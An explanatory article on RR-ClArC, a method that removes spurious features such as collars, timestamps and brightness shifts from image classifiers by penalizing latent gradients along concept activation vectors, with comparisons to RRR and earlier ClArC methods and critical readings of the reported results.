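# RR-ClArC: unlearning spurious features in image classifiers by penalizing latent gradients

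## Spurious features and the earlier ways of correcting them

Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) corrects an image classifier that relies on a spurious feature, which is a property of the input that correlates with the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Maximilian Dreyer and Frederik Pahde, who contributed equally, introduced the method in *From Hope to Safety* with Christopher Anders, Wojciech Samek and Sebastian Lapuschkin. Dreyer and Pahde work at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin, and their co-authors are from the same institute or the Technical University of Berlin. They posted a preprint in August 2023, and the AAAI conference published the paper in March 2024 in its track on safe, robust and responsible AI.

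Dreyer and colleagues give an example from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs labeled with facial attributes, on which they trained networks to predict hair color. Many of the men in the data have dark hair and wear suits, so a visible shirt collar is a fairly good sign that the hair is not blonde. The trained network's output shifts away from "blonde" when a collar is visible, so a blond man in a suit may get the wrong label because of his shirt. Dreyer and colleagues call such a feature a bias, or an artifact when it is something added to the image, such as a timestamp.

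Medical images have the same problem. Dreyer and colleagues cite hospital tags in COVID-19 radiographs. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) mentions melanoma detectors that counted a visible band-aid as evidence against cancer, because band-aids appeared only next to benign lesions in the training data.

Researchers often call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. In 1907, people discovered that Hans was reading the body language of the person asking the questions. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), the horse could not answer without seeing a human face.

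Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a close parallel in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard benchmark of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of its horse pictures carried a source tag in a lower corner. An older type of image classifier, built on Fisher vectors, had learned to use the tag to recognize horses. Removing the tag greatly weakened its "horse" prediction, and pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". A neural network trained on the same pictures responded to the horse and rider, but it used a different shortcut for airplanes, recognizing them partly by the plain blue padding at the image border.

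Both models scored well on the benchmark's test images. Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that test data usually contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so ordinary accuracy overstates how well a model will do elsewhere.

Spurious features can be hard to find. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) added a small grey patch to a quarter of the airplane images in CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs, and then ran a detector that flags images with unusual activations. It did barely better than chance, because the patched images also showed real airplanes and so didn't stand out. The same detector worked perfectly on a deliberate backdoor, where the experimenters put the patch on images of other things and relabeled them "airplane". They therefore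 clustered heatmaps of which pixels drove each prediction, and had people inspect the clusters. The corrections described below all assume that someone has already identified the feature and knows which images contain it.

The obvious remedy is to delete the affected images and retrain the model. Anders and colleagues object that those images also contain useful features, that losing them hurts most where data are scarce, and that the original training may have been very expensive. These objections explain the interest in repairing the existing model.

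### Latent activations and concept activation vectors

A deep network computes its answer layer by layer, so we can divide it in two at a chosen inner layer. The part up to and including that layer is the feature extractor. It turns an image x into a list of m numbers, a(x), called the latent activations, so each image corresponds to a point in an m-dimensional space. The rest of the network is the model head, f̃, which turns those numbers into a score for each class. The whole model is f(x) = f̃(a(x)). Dreyer and colleagues divide their networks at the last convolutional layer, where they think concepts are most likely to be separate from one another.

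Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed a way to locate a human concept in this space. To find "striped", an analyst collects photographs of striped things and random photographs, and runs both sets through the feature extractor. A linear classifier then learns a flat boundary, or hyperplane, that separates the two sets of outputs. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to that hyperplane, pointing toward the striped side. For some concepts, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough.

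With a CAV v of length one, Kim and colleagues could measure how much a class score depends on the concept:

S = ∇f̃ₖ(a(x)) · v

Here ∇f̃ₖ is the latent gradient, the rate at which the score of class k changes as each activation changes. Its inner product with v is the rate at which the score changes along the concept direction. If S is positive for the class "zebra", a small step toward "striped" raises the zebra score. If S is zero, a small step along v does not change the score.

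Every method built on CAVs requires caution, because any two sets of pictures will yield a direction, even two chosen at random. Kim and colleagues guarded against this by repeating the training, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and keeping only concepts whose scores were consistent.

For a spurious feature, the two sets are images with the feature and images without it. Delzer and Bender add that both sets should come from the same class. Otherwise the direction for "collar" would partly be a direction for "dark hair", and removing it would impair the model's ability to detect what it is supposed to detect. Anders and colleagues obtained their CAVs from a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, while Dreyer and colleagues prefer the signal-CAV, which is based on covariance.

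### RRR: penalizing marked pixels

The main earlier method that does without latent space is Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), which Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built around the gradient of the output with respect to the input pixels. A large gradient at a pixel means that changing the pixel would change the prediction. A person marks the pixels that ought to be irrelevant, and training then pushes the gradient there toward zero. The loss is

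L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d · ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual classification error, where yₙₖ is the true label and ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability of class k for image n. The last term keeps the model's weights θ small. The middle term, which is new, adds up the squared gradients at irrelevant pixels only, and λ₁ sets how much they count. The mask A marks these pixels, with Aₙ_d = 1 if pixel d of image n is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. Ross and colleagues shrink gradients in the wrong places instead of enlarging them in the right ones because nobody knows in advance how large a proper gradient should be.

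They tested this on a modified version of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with a small grey square added to a random corner of each image. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A small network that scored 96% on the ordinary test set scored 99.6% on the modified training set and 55% on the modified test set. Penalizing the gradients on the squares solved the problem.

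Dreyer and colleagues criticize RRR because its pixel masks take a lot of labor and work only for features that occupy a particular part of the image. The labor may matter less than it sounds, because on a toy dataset of five-by-five images, Ross and colleagues could switch the rule their model used with 50 marked examples, 0.2% of the data, provided that every training batch included some of them. But those examples were very easy to mark, since the irrelevant pixels were always the same four corners.

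The second criticism is harder to answer. If the spurious feature is a change in overall brightness, the mask has to cover the whole picture, so in a hand X-ray the penalty applies to the bones as much as to the brightness. Ross and colleagues note that a mask of all ones encourages small gradients everywhere. That can help a model generalize, but it does not steer the model away from any particular feature.

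Anders and colleagues had a more general doubt about corrections that work through the loss. Other researchers had shown that one can manipulate a model so that its explanation heatmaps look almost any way one likes while its predictions stay the same. A penalty on explanations might therefore improve the explanation and leave the behavior alone. They concluded that such methods carry no guarantee, and they edited the activations directly. (RR-ClArC, which Anders later co-authored, went back to a penalty in the loss.)

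### P-ClArC and A-ClArC: editing the activations

Anders and colleagues called their two methods Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). Both use a CAV of the spurious feature, so they need only a yes-or-no label for each image, and the feature can be a color cast or a brightness shift as well as a watermark.

Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) removes the feature. It inserts one extra step between the feature extractor and the model head:

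a′ = a − v vᵀ(a − z⁻)

Here z⁻ is the average activation over images without the feature. The number vᵀ(a − z⁻) is the distance along v between this image's activation and that average. Multiplying it by v gives a vector, and subtracting that vector from a moves the activation to the average along v without changing it in any perpendicular direction.

Suppose there are only two activations, the direction v is (1, 0), and clean images average 1 along v. An image with activations a = (5, 2) lies 4 above that average, so P-ClArC subtracts (4, 0) and passes (1, 2) to the head. If the head computes the score 2a₁ + a₂, the score drops from 12 to 4. P-ClArC sets the first activation to 1 for every image, without any training, so the score becomes 2 + a₂, which doesn't depend on the original first activation.

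P-ClArC requires the strong assumption, which Anders and colleagues acknowledge, that every other concept lies in directions perpendicular to v. Clean images should then hardly vary along v, and the projection should hardly move them. Where they do vary, P-ClArC erases the variation, whatever it represented. It can also increase activations. A clean image with a first activation of 0.4 goes to 1 like all the others, so it gains a little of the feature the method is meant to remove.

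Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) adds the feature instead of removing it. The formula is the same except that z⁺, the average over images with the feature, replaces z⁻. If those images average 6 along v, the activations (5, 2) become (6, 2). Adding a feature can be easier than removing it because an opaque watermark, for example, destroys the pixels underneath it, and no formula can recover them.

On its own, this step makes the problem worse because it pushes every image toward the class associated with the feature. In the example, the score rises from 12 to 14. A-ClArC therefore needs fine-tuning, a short period of further training in which images of all classes carry the feature, so the feature becomes a poor predictor of the label. Dreyer and colleagues describe the method as adding the feature to all samples, but the original algorithm applies the edit at random, with a probability the user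 sets. Fine-tuning changes only the layers after the edit. Delzer and Bender explain that if the earlier layers changed too, the network could come to represent the feature along a direction other than v.

### Two complaints about ClArC

Dreyer and colleagues make two criticisms of these methods. The first is that neither can correct one class without affecting the others, because the head computes all its class scores from the same activations. Bareeva and colleagues give the example of a model that may recognize horses by the striped riding hurdles that often appear in photographs of them. Suppressing the hurdle direction may also weaken the related direction for stripes, which the model needs to tell a zebra from a horse. Their own remedy, Reactive ClArC, applies the projection only to some images. Each gradient is computed for a particular output, so a penalty on gradients can in principle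 target one class. Ross and colleagues had mentioned this as a natural extension of RRR but did not try it.

The second complaint is that changing the activations only indirectly changes what the model relies on, and may leave some of the bias in place. In the two-activation example, this can happen with A-ClArC if the edit applies to every training image. The first activation is then always 6 and adds a constant 12 to the score. Fine-tuning can cancel that constant by subtracting 12 at the end, without changing the weight of 2 on the first activation. The training loss would look fine, but the model would be as sensitive to the spurious feature as before. Applying the edit at random makes this less likely, because the head is then trained on both edited and unedited activations, but no term in the loss measures the sensitivity directly.

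This criticism applies less to P-ClArC, because the output cannot change along v after the projection. Any remaining bias must come from parts of the feature that v does not capture.

The "hope" in the paper's title refers to the earlier latent-space methods, which Dreyer and colleagues describe in the abstract as "hoping to enforce the right reasons". RR-ClArC instead penalizes the latent gradient along the CAV directly. The first preprint was subtitled "Unlearning Biases of Deep Models by Enforcing the Right Reasons in Latent Space". The published version replaced "by Enforcing the Right Reasons" with "via Gradient Penalization", a more modest and exact description.

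## How RR-ClArC finds a bias and penalizes its use

RR-ClArC first finds a direction h in latent space for the spurious feature, then fine-tunes the model so that its output stops changing along h. Any error in h carries over into the fine-tuning, so Dreyer and colleagues devote a good part of their paper to how to compute it.

### The signal-CAV

The computation starts with training images from a single class, some with the feature and some without. For the collars in CelebA, the class is "blonde". The feature extractor turns each image into the activations of the last convolutional layer. This layer has many filters, each of which produces a grid of values, one for each region of the image. Dreyer and colleagues keep only the largest value in each grid, so an image becomes a list with one number per filter. (Delzer and Bender remark that the paper gives no reason for this step, and guess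 that it reduces noise.)

The signal-CAV is then

h = Σ (a(x) − ā)(t − t̄)

The sum runs over all the images. The label t is 1 if the image has the feature and 0 otherwise, and ā and t̄ are the averages of the activations and the labels. Each entry of h is therefore proportional to the covariance between one activation and the label. An activation that tends to be higher when the feature is present gets a positive entry, and one that is uncorrelated with the feature gets an entry near zero.

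Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call the same vector a pattern-CAV. They prove that with yes-or-no labels it is simply a difference of averages. If n₊ images have the feature and n₋ do not, then

h = n₊n₋ / (n₊ + n₋) · (ā₊ − ā₋)

where ā₊ and ā₋ are the average activations of the two sets. So the signal-CAV points from the average image without the feature to the average image with it, and it has no settings to tune.

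### Why a classifier's weights can point elsewhere

Earlier methods mostly took the CAV from the weights of a linear classifier. These weights are learned to best separate the two sets, so they don't necessarily point from one set to the other. The following example illustrates this and is not a result from the paper.

Suppose that there are only two activations and that the spurious feature adds (1, 0) to them. Something unrelated, such as the size of the face in the photograph, moves the activations back and forth along (2, 1), and this movement is large. Take four images:

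| Image | Has the feature | Activations | a₁ | a₁ − 2a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | (−2, −1) | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | no | (2, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | yes | (−1, −1) | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | yes | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 |

The first activation alone is a poor detector, since its value is higher for image 2 than for image 3. The combination a₁ − 2a₂ detects the feature perfectly, because moving along (2, 1) changes it by 2 − 2 = 0. A support vector machine (SVM) fitted to these four images would find this direction, (1, −2). But it is about 63 degrees away from the true direction, (1, 0), with a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45. The signal-CAV finds the true direction, because the average activations are (0, 0) without the feature and (1, 0) with it, a difference of (1, 0).

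The feature does not affect the second activation. The classifier gives that activation a weight of −2 only to cancel the unrelated variation. In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) call such variation a distractor and note that it largely determines the direction of a linear model's weights.

Real activations also contain noise in every direction, which weakens the effect. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the formula for linear discriminant analysis, a classical linear classifier. Its weights are the inverse covariance matrix of the data times the difference between the averages. In the example, if the movement along (2, 1) has the size shown in the table and the other noise has variance σ² in each activation, the weights are proportional to (1 + σ², −2). They approach (1, −2) as σ²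 shrinks. With σ² = 1, they point along (1, −1), whose cosine with the true direction, (1, 0), is 0.71. They come close to the true direction only if the noise is much larger than the unrelated variation.

Pahde and colleagues prove that logistic regression and SVMs have the same tendency. They also describe how the scale of the activations can skew the weights. If one activation's values become ten times larger, so does the feature's effect on it, but logistic regression makes the corresponding weight ten times smaller. This shifts the weights away from an activation that the feature strongly affects. Rescaling the activations beforehand helps, though Pahde and colleagues found that signal-CAVs still matched the true direction better.

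Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, explain the difference with two terms that Haufe and colleagues introduced in neuroimaging in 2014. A classifier's weights are a filter, the best direction for detecting a concept. The difference of averages is a pattern, the direction in which the activations move when the concept changes. Correcting a model requires the pattern, while the filter is better for detection. Pahde and colleagues compared the two at all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG-16 and found that the SVM separated the images better, while the signal-CAV was closer to the true direction.

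The signal-CAV also has a weakness, because it picks up anything that differs on average between the two sets. If the images with the feature all resembled image 4, their average and the signal-CAV would both be (3, 1). Taking all the images from one class removes the most obvious difference of this kind, but others can remain.

### Measuring the alignment

Dreyer and colleagues compared the CAVs on three datasets to which they had added spurious features. They hid a message in the least significant bits of the pixels of skin-lesion photographs (ISIC 2019), put timestamps on ImageNet photographs, and brightened X-rays of children's hands (Bone Age). To measure each feature's effect directly, they ran each image through VGG-16 with and without the feature, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and took the cosine between this change and each CAV.

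The signal-CAVs had a cosine above 0.9 with the average change over all images. Classifier weights from an SVM and from ridge, lasso and logistic regression all had cosines below 0.6. A cosine of 0.6, or an angle of 53 degrees, is still far better than chance, because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost perpendicular. Results were similar for two other common image networks, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0.

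Dreyer and colleagues also computed the cosine for each image separately and averaged the results. The averages were lower for every type of CAV, although the signal-CAV often scored twice as high as the others. Some images hardly change when the feature is added, for example when a black timestamp is placed on a dark background, and the small change in their activations can point in almost any direction.

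This test inherently favors the signal-CAV, which is the difference between the average activations with and without the feature. The test compares it with the average change in activations when the feature is added, and these would be identical if both sets contained the same photographs. The experiment therefore mainly shows that different photographs give nearly the same answer, at least when the experimenters have inserted the feature and little else distinguishes the two sets. It doesn't show how well the signal-CAV captures the collars in CelebA, because Dreyer and colleagues had no way to add a collar to a photograph and measure the change.

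For the collars, they relied on heatmaps of the pixels that contribute most to the inner product a · h. The signal-CAV's heatmaps highlighted the collar best, while those of the SVM and ridge regression also highlighted parts of the background. On the other three datasets, the heatmaps of all the CAVs highlighted the feature about equally well, even though the measured cosines were very different. This may be because different directions can respond equally to the feature. In the two-dimensional example, adding the feature raises both a₁ and a₁ − 2a₂ by 1. A heatmap can therefore show that a CAV responds to the feature even when the CAV points 63 degrees away from the feature's direction.

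### Better directions give better corrections

Dreyer and colleagues then ran RR-ClArC on VGG-16 with each type of CAV. On all three datasets, the signal-CAV gave the highest accuracy on the biased test set, in which every image has the spurious feature. Pahde and colleagues repeated the comparison with three networks, using the brightened X-rays and a version of ISIC with timestamps on 1% of the melanoma images. They found these accuracies on the biased test sets, in percent:

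| CAV | VGG-16, Bone Age | VGG-16, ISIC | ResNet-18, Bone Age | ResNet-18, ISIC | EfficientNet-B0, Bone Age | EfficientNet-B0, ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 50 | 28 | 48 | 54 | 46 | 55 |
| Lasso | 55 | 30 | 69 | 54 | 47 | 55 |
| Logistic | 63 | 37 | 74 | 60 | 48 | 54 |
| Ridge | 61 | 31 | 67 | 55 | 49 | 55 |
| SVM | 70 | 36 | 73 | 59 | 50 | 54 |
| Signal | 75 | 69 | 67 | 73 | 61 | 61 |

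The signal-CAV performs best in five of the six columns, in some cases by a wide margin. With VGG-16 on ISIC, it more than doubles the accuracy, while the other CAVs improve it only slightly. Logistic regression does best in the remaining column, ResNet-18 on Bone Age. Pahde and colleagues suggest that other useful signals may correlate with the brightness direction in that network.

The signal-CAV can also reduce accuracy on clean images more than other CAVs do. On ISIC, it lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on these images from 84% to 76%, while the other CAVs left it at 82% or more. When Pahde and colleagues corrected for real band-aids in the ISIC photographs, all the CAVs gave similar accuracies. They note that band-aids had little effect on ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 even before correction, and that their method of pasting band-aids onto test images was error-prone. So the evidence that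 the signal-CAV improves accuracy comes mainly from features that the researchers inserted.

### The penalty

Once h is known, RR-ClArC fine-tunes the model with one extra term in the loss:

L = L_CE + λ · L_RR

L_RR(x) = (∇f̃(a(x)) · h)²

L_CE is the usual classification error (cross-entropy), and λ sets the penalty's weight. The expression in brackets is Kim and colleagues' measure of sensitivity to a concept, which RR-ClArC trains the model to reduce. Squaring it makes the penalty the same whether the feature raises or lowers the score. RRR's penalty has the same form, but uses gradients at marked pixels instead of the latent gradient along a CAV.

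If h is wrong, the penalty can be zero even though the model uses the spurious feature, as the two-dimensional example shows. Suppose the model head computes the score 2a₁ + a₂, so its latent gradient is (2, 1) for every image. Adding the spurious feature raises the score by 2. With the wrong direction, h = (1, −2), the penalty is (2 − 2)² = 0, so fine-tuning would leave the head as it is. With the correct direction, h = (1, 0), the penalty is 2² = 4, and it reaches zero only when the score no longer depends on the first activation.

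A wrong direction can even create a bias. A head that computes a₂ does not respond to the feature, but its penalty along (1, −2) is (−2)² = 4. If training minimized this penalty alone, the head would become 0.4a₁ + 0.2a₂, which responds to the feature.

We can estimate how much the alignment matters with the same kind of calculation. For a linear head that responds only to the spurious feature, minimizing the penalty alone leaves a fraction 1 − c² of the original sensitivity, where c is the cosine between h and the true direction. This fraction is 19% for c = 0.9 and 64% for c = 0.6. Real heads are not exactly linear and the classification error also affects the result, so these figures are only a rough guide to the gap between signal-CAVs and classifier weights.

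Fel and colleagues make the more general point that requiring a linear output to be constant along the filter does not limit how much it responds along the pattern. They tested penalties of this type on Waterbirds, a benchmark where bird type correlates with a land or water background. Results improved steadily as they moved the penalized direction from the filter toward the difference of averages.

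Because the penalty contains a gradient, training requires the derivative of a derivative. Fel and colleagues explain that this takes less computation than one might expect. The software computes the latent gradient in one backward pass and records the calculation. It then takes the inner product of that gradient with h and runs a second backward pass through the record to compute how to change the weights. In a head built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, the size of each change is proportional to the current sensitivity, so the penalty's effect on the weights fades as the sensitivity approaches zero.

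### Why the earlier layers stay frozen

During fine-tuning, Dreyer and colleagues freeze every layer up to and including the one that supplies the CAV. Otherwise, as with A-ClArC, the feature could move away from the direction h.

If the earlier layers were trained too, they would change because of the classification error, not the penalty. Fel and colleagues show that with a ReLU head, a penalty on the latent gradient has no effect on the layers below. But collars still predict hair color in the training data, so a head that ignores them makes more errors on that data. Training could reduce those errors by changing the earlier layers to represent the collar along a direction the penalty does not cover. Freezing those layers prevents this.

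Dreyer and colleagues take the CAV from the last convolutional layer, which leaves little to train. In ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, the trainable part is little more than the final linear classifier, so the linear heads in the example are fairly close to the real case.

### Choosing which classes to correct

A classifier with k classes has k scores, and each has its own sensitivity to the feature. Dreyer and colleagues combine them with a vector m that has one entry per class:

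L_RR(x) = (∇[m · f̃(a(x))] · h)²

If sₖ is the sensitivity of class k, this equals (Σ mₖsₖ)². Setting m to 1 for one class and 0 for all the others penalizes only that class's sensitivity. The model can then stop using timestamps to recognize a tench (a kind of fish) while continuing to use similar shapes to recognize a digital clock. A-ClArC and P-ClArC do not allow this choice of classes.

If every entry of m is set to 1 to correct all the classes, the sensitivities can cancel. Suppose there are two classes, and the feature raises one score at a rate of 3 and lowers the other at a rate of 3. The penalty is (3 − 3)² = 0, although the feature strongly affects the prediction. This situation is natural with two classes, since evidence for "blonde" is evidence against "not blonde".

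Dreyer and colleagues therefore set each entry of m to 1 or −1 at random, and draw new signs for every image. In the example, the two signs agree half the time, and the penalty is 0. The other half of the time they differ, and the penalty is (3 + 3)² = 36. The average is 18, which is 3² + (−3)², the sum of the squared sensitivities. The same holds for any number of classes:

E[(Σ mₖsₖ)²] = Σ sₖ²

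When we multiply out the square, the products of different classes' sensitivities average to zero because their signs are random, leaving only the squared sensitivities. The average penalty is therefore zero only if every class is insensitive to the feature. Computing each sensitivity separately would achieve the same thing, but on ImageNet it would take a thousand backward passes per image instead of one.

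In theory, the weakness of the all-ones vector is serious, because its penalty measures only the sum of the sensitivities, and adding the same amount to every score does not change the predicted probabilities. Training could change a model's sensitivities from 5 and −1 to 3 and −3, which would reduce the penalty from 16 to 0 without changing the predictions. In practice, Dreyer and colleagues found that random signs improved VGG-16's results only slightly. Perhaps reducing the sum also reduces the individual sensitivities, because the classes share most of VGG-16's head.

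Replacing the class scores with the sum of log-probabilities, as in RRR, gave high clean accuracy on Bone Age but failed to remove the reliance on timestamps in ImageNet. It also does not allow corrections for a single class. Replacing the square with an absolute value or a cosine made no significant difference.

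## Results on medical and benchmark images

Dreyer and colleagues tested RR-ClArC on two medical datasets and two collections of everyday photographs, each with one known spurious feature:

| Dataset | Images and task | Spurious feature | Training images with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone Age | 12,611 X-rays of children's hands, five age groups | Raised brightness | 20% of the group aged 92–137 months |
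| ISIC 2019 | 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, eight diagnoses | Message hidden in the pixel values | 8% of melanomas (12.5% for ResNet-18) |
| ImageNet | About 1.3 million photographs, 1,000 classes | Timestamp | 50% of "tench" |
| CelebA | About 33,500 portraits, blonde or not blonde | Visible collar | 6% of blonde people, and more of the others |

Of the spurious features, only the collars were in the original data. The medical results therefore show how well the method removes an artificial feature from a medical classifier, but they aren't direct evidence about features that occur naturally in medical images. Delzer and Bender tested those later.

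The brightness change inserted into Bone Age is more realistic than the hidden message inserted into ISIC. The Bone Age edit moves every pixel 30% of the way to white. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, attribute slight brightness shifts in medical images to the use of different scanners. The ISIC message overwrites the last two or three of the eight bits that store each color value, which changes the value by at most 7 out of 255 and is barely visible.

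To make the networks more sensitive to the timestamps in ImageNet, Dreyer and colleagues added timestamps to 0.1% of the training images from all classes and relabeled those images "tench". By the paper's figures, that is over 1,100 mislabeled images, about twice the number of real tench images with a timestamp. The ImageNet experiment therefore largely tests the removal of a deliberate backdoor.

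The biased test set consists of test images with the feature added or, for CelebA, the test photographs that show a collar. Dreyer and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 with each method for 10 epochs (passes through the training data). They also fine-tuned a "vanilla" model for just as long without correction, and applied P-ClArC to it. All the ClArC methods used signal-CAVs.

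### Accuracy

Each cell gives accuracy on the clean test set, then on the biased one, in percent:

| Dataset and network | Vanilla | RRR | P-ClArC | A-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone Age, VGG-16 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.9 / 77.4 | 77.8 / 69.0 | 78.8 / 77.7 |
| Bone Age, ResNet-18 | 75.1 / 46.3 | 74.5 / 47.9 | 75.0 / 70.7 | 74.8 / 57.4 | 71.1 / 74.2 |
| Bone Age, EfficientNet-B0 | 78.2 / 44.3 | 78.4 / 49.6 | 65.2 / 35.1 | 78.0 / 54.2 | 77.6 / 70.3 |
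| ISIC, VGG-16 | 76.2 / 34.9 | 76.7 / 42.8 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 75.2 / 49.5 | 74.3 / 57.0 |
| ISIC, ResNet-18 | 81.8 / 56.8 | 78.7 / 61.1 | 60.8 / 59.9 | 77.1 / 65.0 | 78.5 / 71.2 |
| ISIC, EfficientNet-B0 | 84.2 / 62.9 | 83.1 / 68.7 | 19.7 / 29.6 | 77.7 / 72.8 | 78.7 / 75.6 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 68.7 / 43.5 | 68.6 / 49.6 | 68.3 / 62.6 | 67.7 / 60.9 | 68.5 / 62.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 66.7 / 52.9 | 66.4 / 59.1 | 67.0 / 61.7 | 65.0 / 63.3 | 66.5 / 64.0 |
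| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 | 73.9 / 53.2 | 73.9 / 59.1 | 74.1 / 54.6 | 71.4 / 69.9 | 73.9 / 70.8 |
| CelebA, VGG-16 | 93.7 / 82.8 | 93.7 / 91.2 | 56.6 / 60.8 | 93.0 / 90.4 | 93.6 / 92.6 |
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 96.8 / 58.3 | 95.5 / 74.7 | 96.5 / 64.4 | 96.1 / 62.9 | 95.8 / 75.3 |
| CelebA, EfficientNet-B0 | 96.6 / 58.3 | 95.4 / 75.6 | 96.8 / 55.0 | 96.7 / 60.6 | 92.0 / 77.6 |

RR-ClArC raises accuracy on biased images in every row, by 10 to 28 points. For VGG-16 on Bone Age, it almost closes the accuracy gap between clean and biased images. For VGG-16 on ISIC, it raises accuracy on biased images from 34.9% to 57.0%, still 17 points below accuracy on clean images.

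RR-ClArC has the highest accuracy on the biased test set in every experiment except VGG-16 on ImageNet, where it ties with P-ClArC at 62.6%. Dreyer and colleagues' claim that it outperforms all competitors across all experiments is therefore slightly too strong. In seven of the twelve rows, including the tie, its lead over the runner-up is two points or less. It leads RRR on CelebA by 1.4, 0.6 and 2.0 points, while the standard errors of those accuracies range from 1.6 to 2.8 points. The reported standard errors for the medical datasets are about as large as the test set sizes alone would produce, so they probably don't include variation between training runs.

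The five larger leads, from 2.8 to 16.1 points, are all on the two medical datasets. RR-ClArC is also more consistent than the other methods. P-ClArC nearly matches it for VGG-16 on Bone Age, but reduces EfficientNet-B0's clean accuracy on ISIC from 84.2% to 19.7%. A-ClArC never fails that badly, but it recovers only 10 points for EfficientNet-B0 on Bone Age, where RR-ClArC recovers 26.

### The cost in clean accuracy

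Dreyer and colleagues also write that RR-ClArC does not significantly hurt performance on clean images. This holds on ImageNet, where the loss is at most 0.2 points. But on ISIC, EfficientNet-B0 loses 5.5 points, several times the standard error, and ResNet-18 loses 3.3. ResNet-18 also loses 4.0 points on Bone Age. On CelebA, EfficientNet-B0 drops from 96.6% to 92.0%, though the standard errors there are 2.0 and 2.8 points.

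Dreyer and colleagues explain that some loss is expected because the direction h may also carry information that the network needs. Whether the correction is worthwhile depends on how common the feature is where the model will be used. For EfficientNet-B0 on ISIC, the correction raises accuracy by 12.7 points on images with the feature and lowers it by 5.5 on the others. Overall accuracy improves only if more than 5.5 / (5.5 + 12.7), or about 30%, of the images have the feature. For ResNet-18 on Bone Age, the threshold is about 13%. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they may not be in medicine.

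### RRR and features that cover the whole image

On Bone Age, VGG-16 has the same accuracies with RRR as the vanilla model. RRR's mask there covers the whole image, including the bones. For this network, the penalty weight that worked best on the validation images was 0.05, compared with 500,000 on CelebA, and at that weight the penalty apparently had almost no effect.

With a full mask, RRR can even penalize a valid feature more than the spurious one. Suppose that brightness and the shape of a bone affect the score equally, so that brightening all the relevant pixels by one unit raises the score by 1 in either case. If the brightness effect is spread over 10,000 pixels, each has a gradient of 0.0001, and the squares add up to 0.0001. If the bone covers 100 pixels, each has a gradient of 0.01, and the squares add up to 0.01. RRR then penalizes the bone a hundred times as much as brightness.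 RR-ClArC avoids this problem because its penalty depends on the direction in latent space, not on the number of pixels.

Dreyer and colleagues conclude that RRR is effective only for features confined to part of the image, as in ImageNet and CelebA. Their argument supports this more clearly than the accuracies do. RRR gains about 6 points on ImageNet, even with exact masks of the timestamps, and 4 to 8 points on ISIC, where the mask covers the whole image. It does much better only on CelebA, where it gains 8 to 17 points.

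Dreyer and colleagues made the CelebA masks by thresholding the CAV's heatmaps, so no one had to outline collars by hand. RRR therefore needed only the same yes-or-no labels as RR-ClArC.

### Remaining sensitivity

To check whether the corrected models still respond to the feature, Dreyer and colleagues used the TCAV score of Kim and colleagues:

TCAV = (number of biased images with ∇f̃(a(x)) · h > 0) / (number of biased images)

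A score of 1 means that a small step along h raises the output for every image with the feature, and 0 means that it does so for none of them. The target is 0.5, because the step should raise or lower an insensitive model's output slightly and at random. For VGG-16 on Bone Age, the score falls from 0.86 to 0.52 with RR-ClArC and to 0.66 with either of the other ClArC methods.

The score records only the sign of the sensitivity, so it can mislead in both directions. After RR-ClArC, ResNet-18 still scores 0.76 on ISIC, which looks like a poor result. After RRR, EfficientNet-B0 scores an ideal 0.50 on CelebA. The appendix therefore also reports the average size of the sensitivity:

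TCAV_sens = average of |∇f̃(a(x)) · h| over the biased images

By this measure, RR-ClArC reduced ResNet-18's sensitivity on ISIC from 8.19 to 0.11, in the paper's units, while RRR reduced EfficientNet-B0's on CelebA only from 1.47 to 1.09. RR-ClArC has the lowest value in eleven of the twelve comparisons. The exception is VGG-16 on ImageNet, where P-ClArC has 0.30 and RR-ClArC 0.33. (The appendix text names RRR as the winner there, but its value in the table is 0.62.)

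These low values are weaker evidence than the accuracies, because RR-ClArC trains the model to minimize almost the same quantity along the same direction h. They confirm that the fine-tuning met its objective, but if h misses part of the feature, the score misses that part too.

Heatmaps provide a check that does not depend on h. For the timestamps and collars, Dreyer and colleagues traced each prediction back to the pixels and calculated what share of the total relevance, positive or negative, fell on the feature:

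| Dataset and network | Vanilla | RRR | P-ClArC | A-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 19.6% | 6.8% | 15.9% | 12.2% | 8.7% |
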